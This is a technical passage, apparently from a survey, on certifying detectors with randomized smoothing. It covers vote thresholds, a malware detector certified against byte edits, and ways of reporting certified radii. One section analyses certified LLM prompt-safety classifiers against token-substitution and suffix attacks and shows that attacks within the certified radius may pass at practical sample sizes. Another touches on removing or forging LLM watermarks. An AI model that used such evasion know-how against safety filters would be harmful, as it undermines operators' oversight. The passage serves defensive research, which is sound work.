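| FPR 0.1%, z = 1.590 | missed | 0.77 | 0.22 |

Reducing the FPR from 6.7% to 1% shrinks the median positive's certified radius by more than half. The negatives' radii grow by the same amount, but this matters little if nobody tries to make negatives look positive.

Anyone who has kept the vote counts can use the formulas to compute the radii for a new threshold without running the model again.

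### Two thresholds in one detector

The operator can also move the base detector's threshold for flagging a single noisy copy. Raising this base threshold makes each copy less likely to vote for an alarm, so p falls. Raising the vote-share threshold does not change p but increases the share of votes needed for an alarm. An operator can reach the same FPR with a high base threshold and a low vote-share threshold, or the reverse.

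Sometimes the choice affects the radii only when the number of copies is limited. If the base detector's score is a linear function of the input, raising the base threshold lowers z by the same amount for every input. Suppose the operator raises it until every z has fallen by 1, then lowers the vote threshold by 1 on the same scale. All the verdicts stay the same, and so do all the radii with unlimited copies. With 1,000 copies and a vote threshold that started at one half, the largest radius that can be certified for an alarm rises from 2.46σ to 3.46σ, because fewer inputs now have votes so close to unanimous that 1,000 copies can't measure them.

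Neural networks aren't linear, so a stricter base threshold may remove most of one input's votes and almost none of another's. The best pair of thresholds therefore has to be found by experiment.

### RS-Del: a malware detector certified against byte edits

Huang and colleagues tested this on their malware detector, RS-Del. Its base detector is MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. RS-Del makes each random copy of a program by deleting each byte independently with probability p_del and joining the remaining bytes. MalConv is trained on such copies.

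The certificate rests on a simple observation. Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes. With probability p_del^r, the random deletion removes all r of them, and what remains is a possible copy of the original file too. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − p_del^r of the votes:

new vote share ≥ p − (1 − p_del^r).

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound covers r edits of any kind, including insertions and deletions. They match the two files through their longest common subsequence, the longest series of bytes that appears in both in the same order, because the half-space argument used for Gaussian noise is intractable for edit distance. Solving for r gives the certified radius

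R = log(1 − |p − t|) / log p_del, rounded down,

for flagged and cleared files alike. This radius has a limit even with unlimited copies. With p_del = 99.5% and t = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies 138 edits and no more.

The main experiments used Sleipnir2, which had 6,905 malicious and 6,999 benign files in its test set. The malicious files came from a public repository and the benign ones from a Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages, so the detector could partly have learned to recognise a file's source. A second collection, VTFeed, came from two weeks of uploads to the scanning service VirusTotal in 2020. Its files counted as malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged them and as benign if none did. Excluding files flagged by 1 to 39 products removed many of the hardest cases.

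For each file, RS-Del used 1,000 copies to choose the verdict and 4,000 to bound the vote share with 95% confidence. The table gives results at majority vote.

| Data | Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none (no smoothing) | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
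| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | none (no smoothing) | 98.9% | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

A detector can work at 99.5% deletion, where each copy keeps about one byte in 200. Together, 1,000 such copies contain about 99% of the file, and Huang and colleagues suggest that some signals, such as file size and byte frequencies, survive deletion. At 99.9% deletion, the copies together contain only about 63% of the file, and accuracy drops sharply.

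The medians are all at or near the largest possible radius, so they mostly reflect the deletion rate. VTFeed has the same medians as Sleipnir2 at 97% and 99% deletion, although its accuracy is 5 and 11 percentage points lower.

### A base threshold tuned on the test set

Huang and colleagues adjusted the base threshold until the FPR on the test set was 0.5%, so that figure is a setting rather than a measurement. It corresponds to 35 false alarms among 6,999 benign files. If the files were independent, the true FPR could be anywhere from about 0.35% to 0.68%. Files from a single machine are probably not fully independent, which widens the range. The reported detection rates may also be slightly too high.

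Huang and colleagues could have avoided this mistake by using Sleipnir2's separate validation set, which has 7,012 benign files. They did calibrate on validation data for their attack experiments. The mistake has little effect on the threshold experiment, because they tuned every setting in the same way and the differences in radius are far larger than an error of this size could produce.

### The threshold experiment

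Using Sleipnir2 with 99.5% deletion, Huang and colleagues lowered the vote-share threshold in steps and raised the base threshold each time to bring the FPR back to 0.5%. In the table, the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious files the detector missed. The last column comes from running the radius formula backwards from the malicious median.

| Vote-share threshold | FNR | Median radius, malicious (largest possible) | Median radius, benign (largest possible) | Vote share behind the malicious median |
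|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 (138) | 137 (138) | at least 99.7% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 (459) | 20 (21) | 99.8% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 (597) | 10 (10) | 99.5% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 (918) | 1 (2) | 95.6% |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 (1,057) | 0 (0) | 92.6% |

Lowering the vote threshold from 50% to 5% raised the median certified radius on malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes and reduced it on benign files from 137 to 10 bytes. The false negative rate stayed near 7% throughout. The base threshold was also stricter; without that change, lowering the vote threshold could only have added false alarms.

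The gain was so large because, at majority vote, nearly all copies of a typical malicious file voted for an alarm, so its radius was already at the limit. A stricter base threshold removed almost none of those votes, while the lower vote threshold raised the limit fourfold. Below 5% there was no further gain, because the base threshold was strict enough to remove several per cent of the typical file's votes. At 0.5% its radius was shorter than at 5%.

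A 5% threshold is clearly better than a 50% threshold for an operator concerned only about evasion. However, at 5%, the certificate for a typical benign file does not cover eleven or more edits. Huang and colleagues accept this for malware, but the lower threshold would be a poor choice where attackers also try to cause false alarms.

### Safety detectors for prompts

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, lower the vote threshold much further. Their detectors are language models instructed to label a user's request "safe" or "unsafe". To smooth a detector, they alter each token (a word or piece of a word) in the request with probability β, have a second model repair the text, and pass the result to the detector. One version masks the chosen tokens and another replaces them with random ones. The radius is measured in token substitutions,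 and the threat model excludes insertions and deletions.

On 50 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection, a GPT-4o detector using random replacement with β = 0.1 had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. A detector using Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, averaged 1.54. Each certificate used a million copies and held with 99% confidence, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight graphics cards.

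In a second setting, meant to resemble attacks that add a suffix to a request, Llama-3-8B reached an average certified radius of 6.41. The smoothing left the first ten tokens of the request untouched and covered the rest plus a block of padding, with β = 0.25. The radius covers substitutions of about six tokens in that region, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector withstands any added suffix of six tokens.

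All these radii are for a vote threshold of 0.000046. The detector raises an alarm if more than about one copy in 22,000 looks unsafe. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average for six combinations of detector and noise at higher thresholds, using β = 0.1 and no suffix:

| Vote-share threshold | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement | Largest possible radius, masking |
|---|---|---|---|
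| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the certificate for masking, which has the same form as that of RS-Del. After d substitutions the vote share is at least p − (1 − β^d), because only copies that mask all d changed tokens are unaffected by the attack. With β = 0.1, even a unanimous vote guarantees a share of only 0.1 after one substitution, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three. Sampling a million copies cannot prove that the vote is unanimous, so the guaranteed share after one substitution is slightly below 0.1, and a threshold of 0.1 leaves no certified radius.

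RS-Del avoids this problem by deleting 99.5% of a file, but deleting that much of a short request would leave almost nothing. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.5, the average radius of Llama-3-8B with masking fell from 1.82 to 0.94, because the noise masked the words that made the request harmful. The suffix setting tolerates more noise only because ten tokens always stay intact. By the same formula, the largest possible radius in that setting with masking is 7 at the threshold of 0.000046, 1 at a threshold of 0.1, and 0 at 0.5.

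### What a threshold of 0.000046 implies for false alarms

At such a low threshold, most detectors would flag nearly everything. Detector A would have an FPR of 99%. If a base detector mislabelled one in a thousand noisy copies of each harmless request, the smoothed detector would flag every harmless request. Chen and colleagues therefore instructed their detectors to answer "safe" whenever a request was unclear.

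The paper sets the threshold using harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of test questions for chatbots, with 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. If the detector labels none of a prompt's copies unsafe, the 99% upper bound on that prompt's unsafe vote share is 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), or 0.000046. This doesn't bound the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless prompts that the detector would flag. The FPR that accompanies the certificates is therefore unknown, and the paper states that it does not establish an FPR of zero. Even if the detector flagged none of 100 fresh harmless prompts, an FPR of 3% would still be plausible, and an operator who handles a million requests a day would need a far tighter bound.

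One result suggests that false alarms are a real concern. The researchers estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker must change to remove the harmful meaning from each request, and found that the meaning was sure to survive only 2.12 changes on average. With GPT-4o repairing the masked text, the Llama-3-8B detector had a larger average certified radius of 2.76. So for at least some requests, the certificate guarantees an alarm on nearby texts that are no longer harmful by the researchers' estimate.

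The low threshold also makes the guarantee hard to use. An attack within the radius may push the vote share down to just above 0.000046, and a vote of 1,000 copies would then contain even one "unsafe" label less than 5% of the time. An operator would need about 100,000 copies per request to tell such an attack from a harmless prompt. With the number of copies practical for a language model, most worst-case attacks inside the certified radius would get through.

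### Median smoothing: certificates for scores

A vote reduces every noisy copy to yes or no. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, certify the score itself. They run the base detector on the noisy copies and take the median of its scores, or another percentile, as the smoothed score. If q is the chosen percentile, written as a fraction, then under any attack shorter than ε the smoothed score stays between two other percentiles of the scores on the unaltered input:

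lower percentile = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ ), upper percentile = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ ).

For an attack of length σ, the bounds on the median score are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The proof applies the smoothing theorem to the yes-or-no question "is the score below λ?" for every cut-off λ.

A smoothed detector has a base threshold c for the scores and a vote threshold t for the share of copies that score above c. That share is more than t exactly when the (1 − t) quantile of the scores is above c. A majority vote therefore compares the median score with c, and a vote threshold of 0.1 compares the 90th percentile with c. An operator who stores the scores instead of the votes can choose both thresholds afterwards, provided they use calibration data to do so.

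The average is the more obvious smoothed score, but its guarantee depends on the full range of possible scores. Suppose scores can run from 0 to 100, and the noisy copies' scores are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 2. Under an attack of length σ, the median is guaranteed to stay between 48 and 52, but the average is only guaranteed to stay between 16 and 84, no matter how little the scores vary. If scores are unbounded, the average has no useful guarantee, while the median still does.

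Chiang and colleagues built their method for object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture. They smoothed the YOLOv3 detector with σ = 0.25 and 2,000 noisy copies per picture, and certified each edge of each box against attacks of size up to 0.36. Average precision, a measure similar to the area under a precision-recall curve, fell from 48.7% to 32.0% on unaltered pictures, and certified average precision was only 4.2%. Part of the loss comes from matching boxes between copies, which a detector with a single score doesn't have to do. One attack reduced recall by 1.1%, which Chiang and colleagues take as a sign that the certificate is very conservative. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated its direction from five noisy copies, so a stronger one might have reduced recall further.

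"Median smoothing" is easily confused with "median certified radius". Median smoothing scores an input by taking a median over its noisy copies, while the median certified radius is the median of the radii of the inputs in a test set. The RS-Del figures of 137 and 578 bytes are median certified radii, taken over files.

### Certified confidence

When scores run from 0 to 1, one advantage of the average is that it keeps information about how sure the base model was. A vote counts a copy with 51% confidence the same as one with 99%. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) found very little correlation between the certified radius and the model's confidence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Many ImageNet pictures had a large radius but low confidence, though confidence is naturally lower when a model chooses among 1,000 categories.

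They therefore certify the distance within which the average confidence stays above a chosen threshold. If only the average e is known, the radius for a threshold c is

R = σ [ Φ⁻¹(e) − Φ⁻¹(c) ],

the formula for a flagged input with e in place of the vote share. The worst case behind it is a model with confidence 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other. The scores of the noisy copies often rule that model out, so Kumar and colleagues use their whole distribution. They pick cut-offs s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, let pⱼ be a lower bound on the share of copies with a score of at least sⱼ, and show that after an attack of length R the average is at least

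s₁ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − R/σ) + (s₂ − s₁) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − R/σ) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) Φ(Φ⁻¹(pₙ) − R/σ).

Each term treats "the score is at least sⱼ" as a separate vote. The bound falls as R grows, so a simple search finds the largest R that keeps it above c.

In the paper's example, a model gives every noisy copy a confidence of 0.55. With c = 0.5, the average alone certifies a radius of 0.13σ, whereas knowing the full distribution of confidences would certify any distance. A finite sample certifies a radius between these two. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the share of copies at 0.55 or above is provably at least 99.4%, which gives a radius of 1.17σ. The formula based on the average gives 0.11σ from the same sample.

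Kumar and colleagues note that their method doesn't guarantee that the base model's confidence is calibrated. An operator who wants to use the certified score in a cost calculation has to check calibration separately, on inputs with the same prevalence as in deployment.

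## Summarising certified radii over a test set

A certified radius applies to a single input, so certifying a test set produces hundreds or thousands of radii. Papers usually report their median or average. Either figure can change a great deal with the treatment of wrong verdicts, the mix of classes and the number of noisy copies, even when the detector's decisions stay the same.

### The certified accuracy curve and the median

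Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of all test inputs, including wrong verdicts and abstentions, that are decided correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Its curve never rises as r grows. Cohen and colleagues call their measured curve approximate because each radius has a small chance of being too large, but they found the difference from the exact curve negligible when the error allowance α is small.

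The median certified radius is the middle value when all the radii are sorted. If every error and abstention counts as a radius of zero, then certified accuracy at any r above zero is the fraction of inputs with a radius of at least r, so the median is the radius at which the certified accuracy curve crosses 50%.

A reader can therefore find this median in any published table of certified accuracies. The ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, so its median is just under 0.5. Their classifier with σ = 1.00 labelled only 44% of unaltered pictures correctly, so its median is zero, although it certified 12% of the pictures out to a radius of 3.0.

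The median certified radius of detector A's positives is 0.375 under majority voting and 0.168 at the threshold for a 1% FPR.

### Errors and abstentions

Some papers leave wrong verdicts out of the median, and others let them keep their certified radii. For detector A's positives, the choice matters more as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | TPR | Median, misses as zero | Median, misses left out | Median, misses keep their radius |
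|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93% | 0.375 | 0.396 | 0.376 |
| FPR 1% | 75% | 0.168 | 0.248 | 0.21 |
| FPR 0.1% | 46% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

At an FPR of 0.1%, detector A misses more than half of the attacks, so counting misses as zero gives a median of zero. The other two conventions give a median of about 0.16, close to the figure for a 1% FPR with misses counted as zero. Letting misses keep their radii is the hardest convention to defend for a detector, because a missed attack with a large radius raises the median even though the detector will still miss it after small changes.

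It isn't always clear from a table whether misclassified images keep their radii in the median or count as zero. For ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10, Khilji and colleagues report a median radius of 0.392 over all test images, and certified accuracies of 55% at radius 0.3 and 39% at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy therefore falls to 50% near radius 0.37, which is below the reported median, so the misclassified images must have kept their radii. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set of similar pictures, where the model mislabelled 35% of the images instead of 21%. The reported median there is 0.25, while certified accuracy falls to 50% at about 0.16.

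Leaving errors out can even reverse a trend. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained and certified CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven noise levels and averaged the radii in two ways:

| σ | Average radius, errors as zero | Average radius, correct pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
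| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The average certified radius over correctly classified pictures always rises with the noise level σ. If errors count as zero, the average peaks at σ = 0.50 and then falls. Dividing the average that counts errors as zero by the average over correct pictures gives the share of pictures classified correctly. This share drops from about 82% at σ = 0.12 to about 18% at σ = 3.00, so the classifier with the largest average radius over correct pictures is wrong about four pictures in five.

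*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) shows the same problem in models that predict an angle. At a radius of 0.15, the new method gave certified predictions within 10° of the correct angle for 95% of all test inputs, while two older methods did so for 39% and 2%. Among certified inputs alone, all the methods scored close to 100%. This second score helps a user judge how far to trust a certificate, but it can't distinguish a method that certifies nearly every input from one that certifies almost none.

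### Pooled classes

The median certified radius over positives and negatives together can stay the same or rise while positives become less protected. Moving detector A's threshold from majority vote to a 1% FPR lowers the positives' median from 0.375 to 0.168 and raises the negatives' median from 0.375 to 0.58. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the pooled median is 0.375 at both thresholds. With 10% positives, it rises from 0.375 to 0.55, even though attacks became easier to hide.

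Differences in accuracy between classes also grow with the noise. In the experiments of Mohapatra and colleagues, the classifier with σ = 0.12 labelled 67% of cats and 92% of cars correctly. With σ = 1.00, it labelled 22% of cats and 68% of ships correctly. They explain that if a class occupies a small region surrounded by another class, most noisy copies of its members land outside the region, so smoothing shrinks the region and can eliminate it. They prove that training on noisy pictures doesn't necessarily prevent this.

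A detector's positives could easily be such a class, since attacks may form small clusters among varied harmless inputs. A figure pooled over both classes would then reflect the large radii of the harmless inputs and hide the loss on attacks.

### Medians at the ceiling

If more than half of the inputs in the median have unanimous votes, the median equals the radius ceiling, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

A unanimous vote requires a high but not exceptional vote share. An input with vote share p gets a unanimous vote from N copies with probability pᴺ, so it has an even chance of unanimity when p = 0.5^(1/N). That is 99.65% for 200 copies and 99.93% for 1,000.

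Zhenpeng Li's *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (July 2026) contains several saturated medians. Li fine-tuned two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to read the features of a network connection as text and name the type of traffic. The noise affects only features that the sender controls directly, such as port numbers, packet counts and flags. Each training example came with two noisy copies.

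Li certified 40 connections per class in each of three public data sets, except for one class with only eight available. This gave 160 connections from CIC-IDS-2018, 120 from HIKARI-2021 and 168 from RT-IoT2022. Every noisy copy needs a run of the language model, so Li used only 200 copies for each certificate. With α = 0.001, the largest radius Li could certify was therefore 1.826σ. The median radii exclude abstentions, while certified accuracy counts both abstentions and errors as failures.

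| Data and model | σ | Ceiling | Median radius | Certified accuracy at 0.05 | Certified accuracy at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI, Qwen3 | 0.25 | 0.456 | 0.456 | 100% | 100% |
| HIKARI, Qwen3 | 0.5 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 100% | 100% |
| HIKARI, Qwen3 | 1 | 1.826 | 1.826 | 100% | 100% |
| HIKARI, LLaMA3 | 0.25 | 0.456 | 0.456 | 82% | 70% |
| CIC, LLaMA3 | 0.25 | 0.456 | 0.456 | 76% | 71% |
| CIC, LLaMA3 | 0.5 | 0.913 | 0.762 | 79% | 75% |
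| CIC, LLaMA3 | 1 | 1.826 | 0.958 | 67% | 65% |
| CIC, Qwen3 | 0.25 | 0.456 | 0.339 | 68% | 59% |
| RT-IoT, LLaMA3 | 0.25 | 0.456 | 0.045 | 4% | 4% |
| RT-IoT, LLaMA3 | 1 | 1.826 | 0.139 | 8% | 6% |

All three medians for Qwen3 on HIKARI equal the ceiling, so their values (0.456, 0.913 and 1.826) can be calculated from σ, N and α without running the model. They show only that at least half of Qwen3's inputs had nearly unanimous votes. The underlying certificates are still valid, and the larger noise does support larger guarantees.

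At σ = 0.25, three combinations of data and model have the same median certified radius, 0.456, although their certified accuracy at radius 0.05 is 100%, 82% and 76%. In Li's threat model, an attacker can change each of HIKARI's 25 controllable features by up to 0.05, which allows an l2 change of 0.05 × √25 = 0.25. The difference is larger at that radius, where Qwen3 is correct and certified on 100% of connections and LLaMA3 on 65%. LLaMA3 falls short on about a third of connections even though its median is 1.8 times the required radius, which is within the range of 1.8 to 5 times that Li presents as a sign of comfortable margins.

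A median radius is more informative when it is below the ceiling. LLaMA3's median of 0.958 on CIC at σ = 1 is well below it and corresponds to a typical vote of a little over 90%.

Leaving out abstentions inflates the median radius in the RT-IoT rows. At σ = 0.25 the detector abstained on 78% of the connections, so the median of 0.045 describes only the remaining 22%. If abstentions were counted as zero, the median would be zero. When Li trained on four noisy copies of each example instead of two, abstentions fell to 12% and certified accuracy at radius 0.05 rose from 4% to 76%.

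A saturated median also depends heavily on the sampling budget. When Li repeated six certifications with 1,000 copies instead of 200, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 rose by at most 4.1 percentage points. But the same change raises the ceiling at σ = 0.25 from 0.456 to 0.62, so a median at the ceiling could rise by 35% with no change to the model. The median in Huang and colleagues' malware study is also nearly saturated, at 137 bytes against a ceiling of 138.

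### The average certified radius

Research on randomized smoothing has relied more on the average certified radius (ACR) than on the median. ACR is the mean radius over the test set, with each error counted as a radius of zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using ACR.

They first prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Take a classifier that gives every input the same label, namely the most common of the K classes in the test set. At least 1/K of the inputs belong to that class. On each of them the vote is correct and unanimous, so the radius is at the ceiling, and

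ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

The right-hand side grows without limit as N increases. To push the ACR above any chosen value M, it is enough to take N greater than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The printed proof has this fraction upside down, which doesn't affect the theorem.)

The growth is extremely slow. With two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the useless classifier has an ACR of 1.9 with 100,000 copies, and an ACR of 3 would take about 7 billion copies per input. The theorem alone would therefore be a weak objection in practice. A comparison at ordinary budgets is more damaging. In the same two-class setting, Sun, Mao and colleagues compare the useless classifier with one that gives 90% of its votes to the correct class on every input:

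| Copies N | ACR, always the same label | ACR, 90% of votes correct on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1.28 |

The ranking by ACR reverses twice as the number of copies, N, rises from 50 to 200, although neither classifier changes. Above 200 copies, the useless classifier always has the higher ACR. Most published comparisons use 100,000 copies for every model, which avoids the reversals but leaves the useless classifier ahead. The number of copies varies between applications, so a ranking by ACR at 100,000 copies may not hold in practice.

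The second objection is that the ACR gives too much weight to easy inputs, meaning those with a vote share close to 1. The slope of the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is 2.5σ at a vote share of one half and more than 3,000σ near the highest share that 100,000 copies can certify. Raising an input's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens its radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. This adds as much to the ACR as raising another input's share from 0 to 0.76, while raising that share from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

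To find out whether this bias had affected research, Sun, Mao and colleagues compared the original method of training on noisy pictures with five later methods that have a higher ACR. On CIFAR-10, the later methods produced more pictures with a vote share near 1, but also more with a share near 0. During training with CAT-RS, the method with the highest ACR, an easy picture influenced the model's parameters about four times as strongly as a hard one. In the original method, an easy picture had less than half the influence of a hard one.

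They then deliberately raised the ACR by neglecting hard inputs. Partway through training, they discarded the pictures with low vote shares, up to 42% of the training set. They sampled the easiest of the remaining pictures more often and searched for noise patterns that could still fool the model on them. This produced the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. On ImageNet, it reproduced 85% to 97% of the gain in ACR that other researchers had made over the original method.

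The certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 show what a higher ACR can conceal. The median in the last column is the point where each curve crosses 50%:

| Training method | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise training | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% | about 0.05 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% | 0 |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% | 0 |
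| Neglecting hard inputs | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% | 0 |

The method with the highest ACR labels the fewest unaltered pictures correctly. At radius 0.5 it certifies only as many pictures as the original method, although its ACR is 58% higher. At radius 2.0 it certifies more than three times as many, so it is the better choice for someone who expects attacks of that size. Sun, Mao and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii, but they object that the ACR makes a trade-off between small and large radii look like a plain improvement.

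A survey found 13 papers at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that proposed general smoothing methods and used the standard certification algorithm. Ten claimed the best results so far, and eight of those ten reported the average certified radius (ACR). In seven of the eight, the new method did not have higher certified accuracy at every radius, so the claim rested on the ACR alone.

They recommend instead reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels when N and α are fixed. When budgets vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares for the correct class, measured with about 100,000 copies. A reader can convert this distribution into certified accuracy for any budget without running the model. For example, with σ = 1, N = 100 and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of at least 0.81. In one of their models, 31.6%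 of pictures reach that share, so this is its expected certified accuracy at that radius.

One model is better than another at every budget if it has more inputs at or above each vote share from 0.5 to 1. Often neither model meets this condition. At σ = 0.5, the model with the highest ACR had the fewest images above each vote share up to about 0.75.

### Whether the median does better

A few very large radii have little effect on the median. Raising the vote shares of inputs whose radii are already above the median leaves it unchanged, so a researcher couldn't raise the median by improving only the easiest inputs, which is how the ACR experiment raised ACR.

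The median certified radius can be high even for a useless detector. If a smoothed detector flags every input with unanimous votes, each correct verdict gets the largest radius possible at that noise level and sampling budget, and each wrong verdict counts as zero. Its median is therefore that largest radius if 51% of the test set are positives, but zero if 49% are. In the collection of industrial photographs where 73% of the test pictures show a defect, flagging every picture would give the largest possible median.

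If misclassified examples are left out or counted with their radii, the useless detector reaches the ceiling on every test set that contains at least one positive. Li's study reports a similar result for LLaMA3 models trained on one data set and tested on another, with three equally common classes. The models never abstained, and their accuracy and certified accuracy were both 33.3%, the score a model would get by naming the same class every time. Li gives no median radius for this test, but a model that always voted for the same class would have a median at the ceiling under the study's convention.

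The median also doesn't reflect how small the radii in the lower half are. A detector that misses 49% of attacks and certifies the rest to a radius of 0.375 has the same median as detector A, which misses 7%. In the CIFAR-10 table, three methods with different curves all have a median of zero, and the original method's median is 0.05 higher.

Two detectors can even rank one way by the median and the other way at the radius that matters. Detector X, which has the same AUC as detector A, is an example. If it uses the same noise and a majority vote, the radii for positives compare as follows:

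| Measure on positives | Detector A | Detector X |
|---|---|---|
| Median radius | 0.375 | 0.218 |
| Flagged, no attack | 93% | 96% |
| Flagged with a radius of at least 0.05 | 90% | 91% |
| Flagged with a radius of at least 0.2 | 76% | 56% |

Detector A's median certified radius is 72% larger than detector X's, but detector X certifies slightly more attacks against changes of up to 0.05. The two detectors' curves cross at a radius of about 0.06.

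### Reporting the radii

Reporting the whole curve avoids most of these problems. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed curves of this kind in place of robustness figures for a single distance. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) explains why no single distance is enough. For any two non-overlapping sets of distances, one can construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier has fewer robust errors at every distance in one set and the second has fewer at every distance in the other. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates models with attacks, and its main tool is also a curve, showing how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows.

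A detector needs separate certified-accuracy curves for positives and negatives. Separate curves reveal a detector that flags everything, because its curve for negatives is zero at every radius. The per-class figures should include the number of inputs in each class. On HIKARI, LLaMA3's certified accuracy at 0.05 was 82% over all classes but averaged 72% over the two attack classes. But with 40 connections per class, the uncertainty for a single class is about 15 percentage points either way.

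If there is room for only a few numbers, lower quantiles should accompany the median. The 25th percentile is the radius that three quarters of the inputs reach, again with errors as zero. For detector A:

| Figure | Majority vote | FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Positives, 25th percentile | 0.21 | 0 |
| Positives, median | 0.375 | 0.168 |
| Positives, 75th percentile | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Negatives, median | 0.375 | 0.58 |

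The 25th-percentile radius of zero at a 1% FPR shows that the detector misses at least a quarter of the attacks. Reporting the ceiling, σ, N and α beside the median lets a reader see whether the median is saturated. If it is, evaluators can use more copies or report a figure that isn't saturated, such as a lower quantile.

A median from a finite test set also needs a confidence interval, which can be read from the sorted radii without assuming anything about their distribution. Each radius has an even chance of falling below the true median, so the number below it follows the same distribution as the number of heads in n coin tosses. In 500 tosses, the number of heads is between 228 and 272 about 95.6% of the time. The interval from the 228th smallest radius to the 273rd therefore contains the true median with that probability. For other sample sizes, the lower rank is roughly n/2 − 0.98√n,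 and the upper rank is n + 1 minus the lower one.

With 500 positives, detector A's interval at a 1% FPR would typically run from 0.14 to 0.20. With 40 positives, the number Li had per class, it runs from the 14th to the 27th smallest radius, or about 0.07 to 0.27. The interval is valid only if the inputs are independent, and it applies to the median at the chosen number of copies, not the median with unlimited copies.

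When the median is saturated, both ends of the interval can lie at the ceiling, giving it zero width. With 500 inputs, this happens if 273 or more have unanimous votes. The interval then looks precise, even though the median for an unlimited vote could be far larger.

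## Error rates under attack: certified TPR, certified FPR and guaranteed AUC

An operator can find how many altered attacks a detector will still catch, and how many false alarms an attacker could cause, by recalculating the usual error rates as if the attacker had changed each input in the worst possible way. A median radius doesn't give either number.

Certified TPR at radius r is the share of real positives that stay flagged under every allowed change of size up to r. Certified FPR at radius r is the share of real negatives that the detector either flags already or might flag after some allowed change of size up to r. On the test set, the true TPR under attack is at least the certified TPR, and the true FPR is at most the certified FPR. An input without a certificate therefore counts as a miss if it is a positive and as a false alarm if it is a negative.

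### Who attacks, and which inputs

The threat model determines which of the two rates must be certified. If attackers only hide positives, the operator needs the certified TPR and the ordinary FPR. If they only cause false alarms, the operator needs the ordinary TPR and the certified FPR. If they do both, the operator needs both certified rates.

The choice can make a detector look strong or useless. At a vote threshold of 5%, Huang and colleagues' byte-deletion malware detector has large certified radii on malicious files, but no benign file has a radius above 10 edits, so its certified FPR at 11 edits is 100%.

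A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the operator of a language model plants in its output so that a detector can later recognise the text. An attacker can lower the detector's TPR by rewriting the text to remove the pattern, or raise its FPR by forging the pattern in text that the model never wrote. *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on removal. It smooths the detector by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the numbers that represent each word and randomly reordering words within groups of length λ. If the leading verdict has vote share p_A and the other p_B, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for changes to the words and λ(p_A − p_B) for changes to their order.

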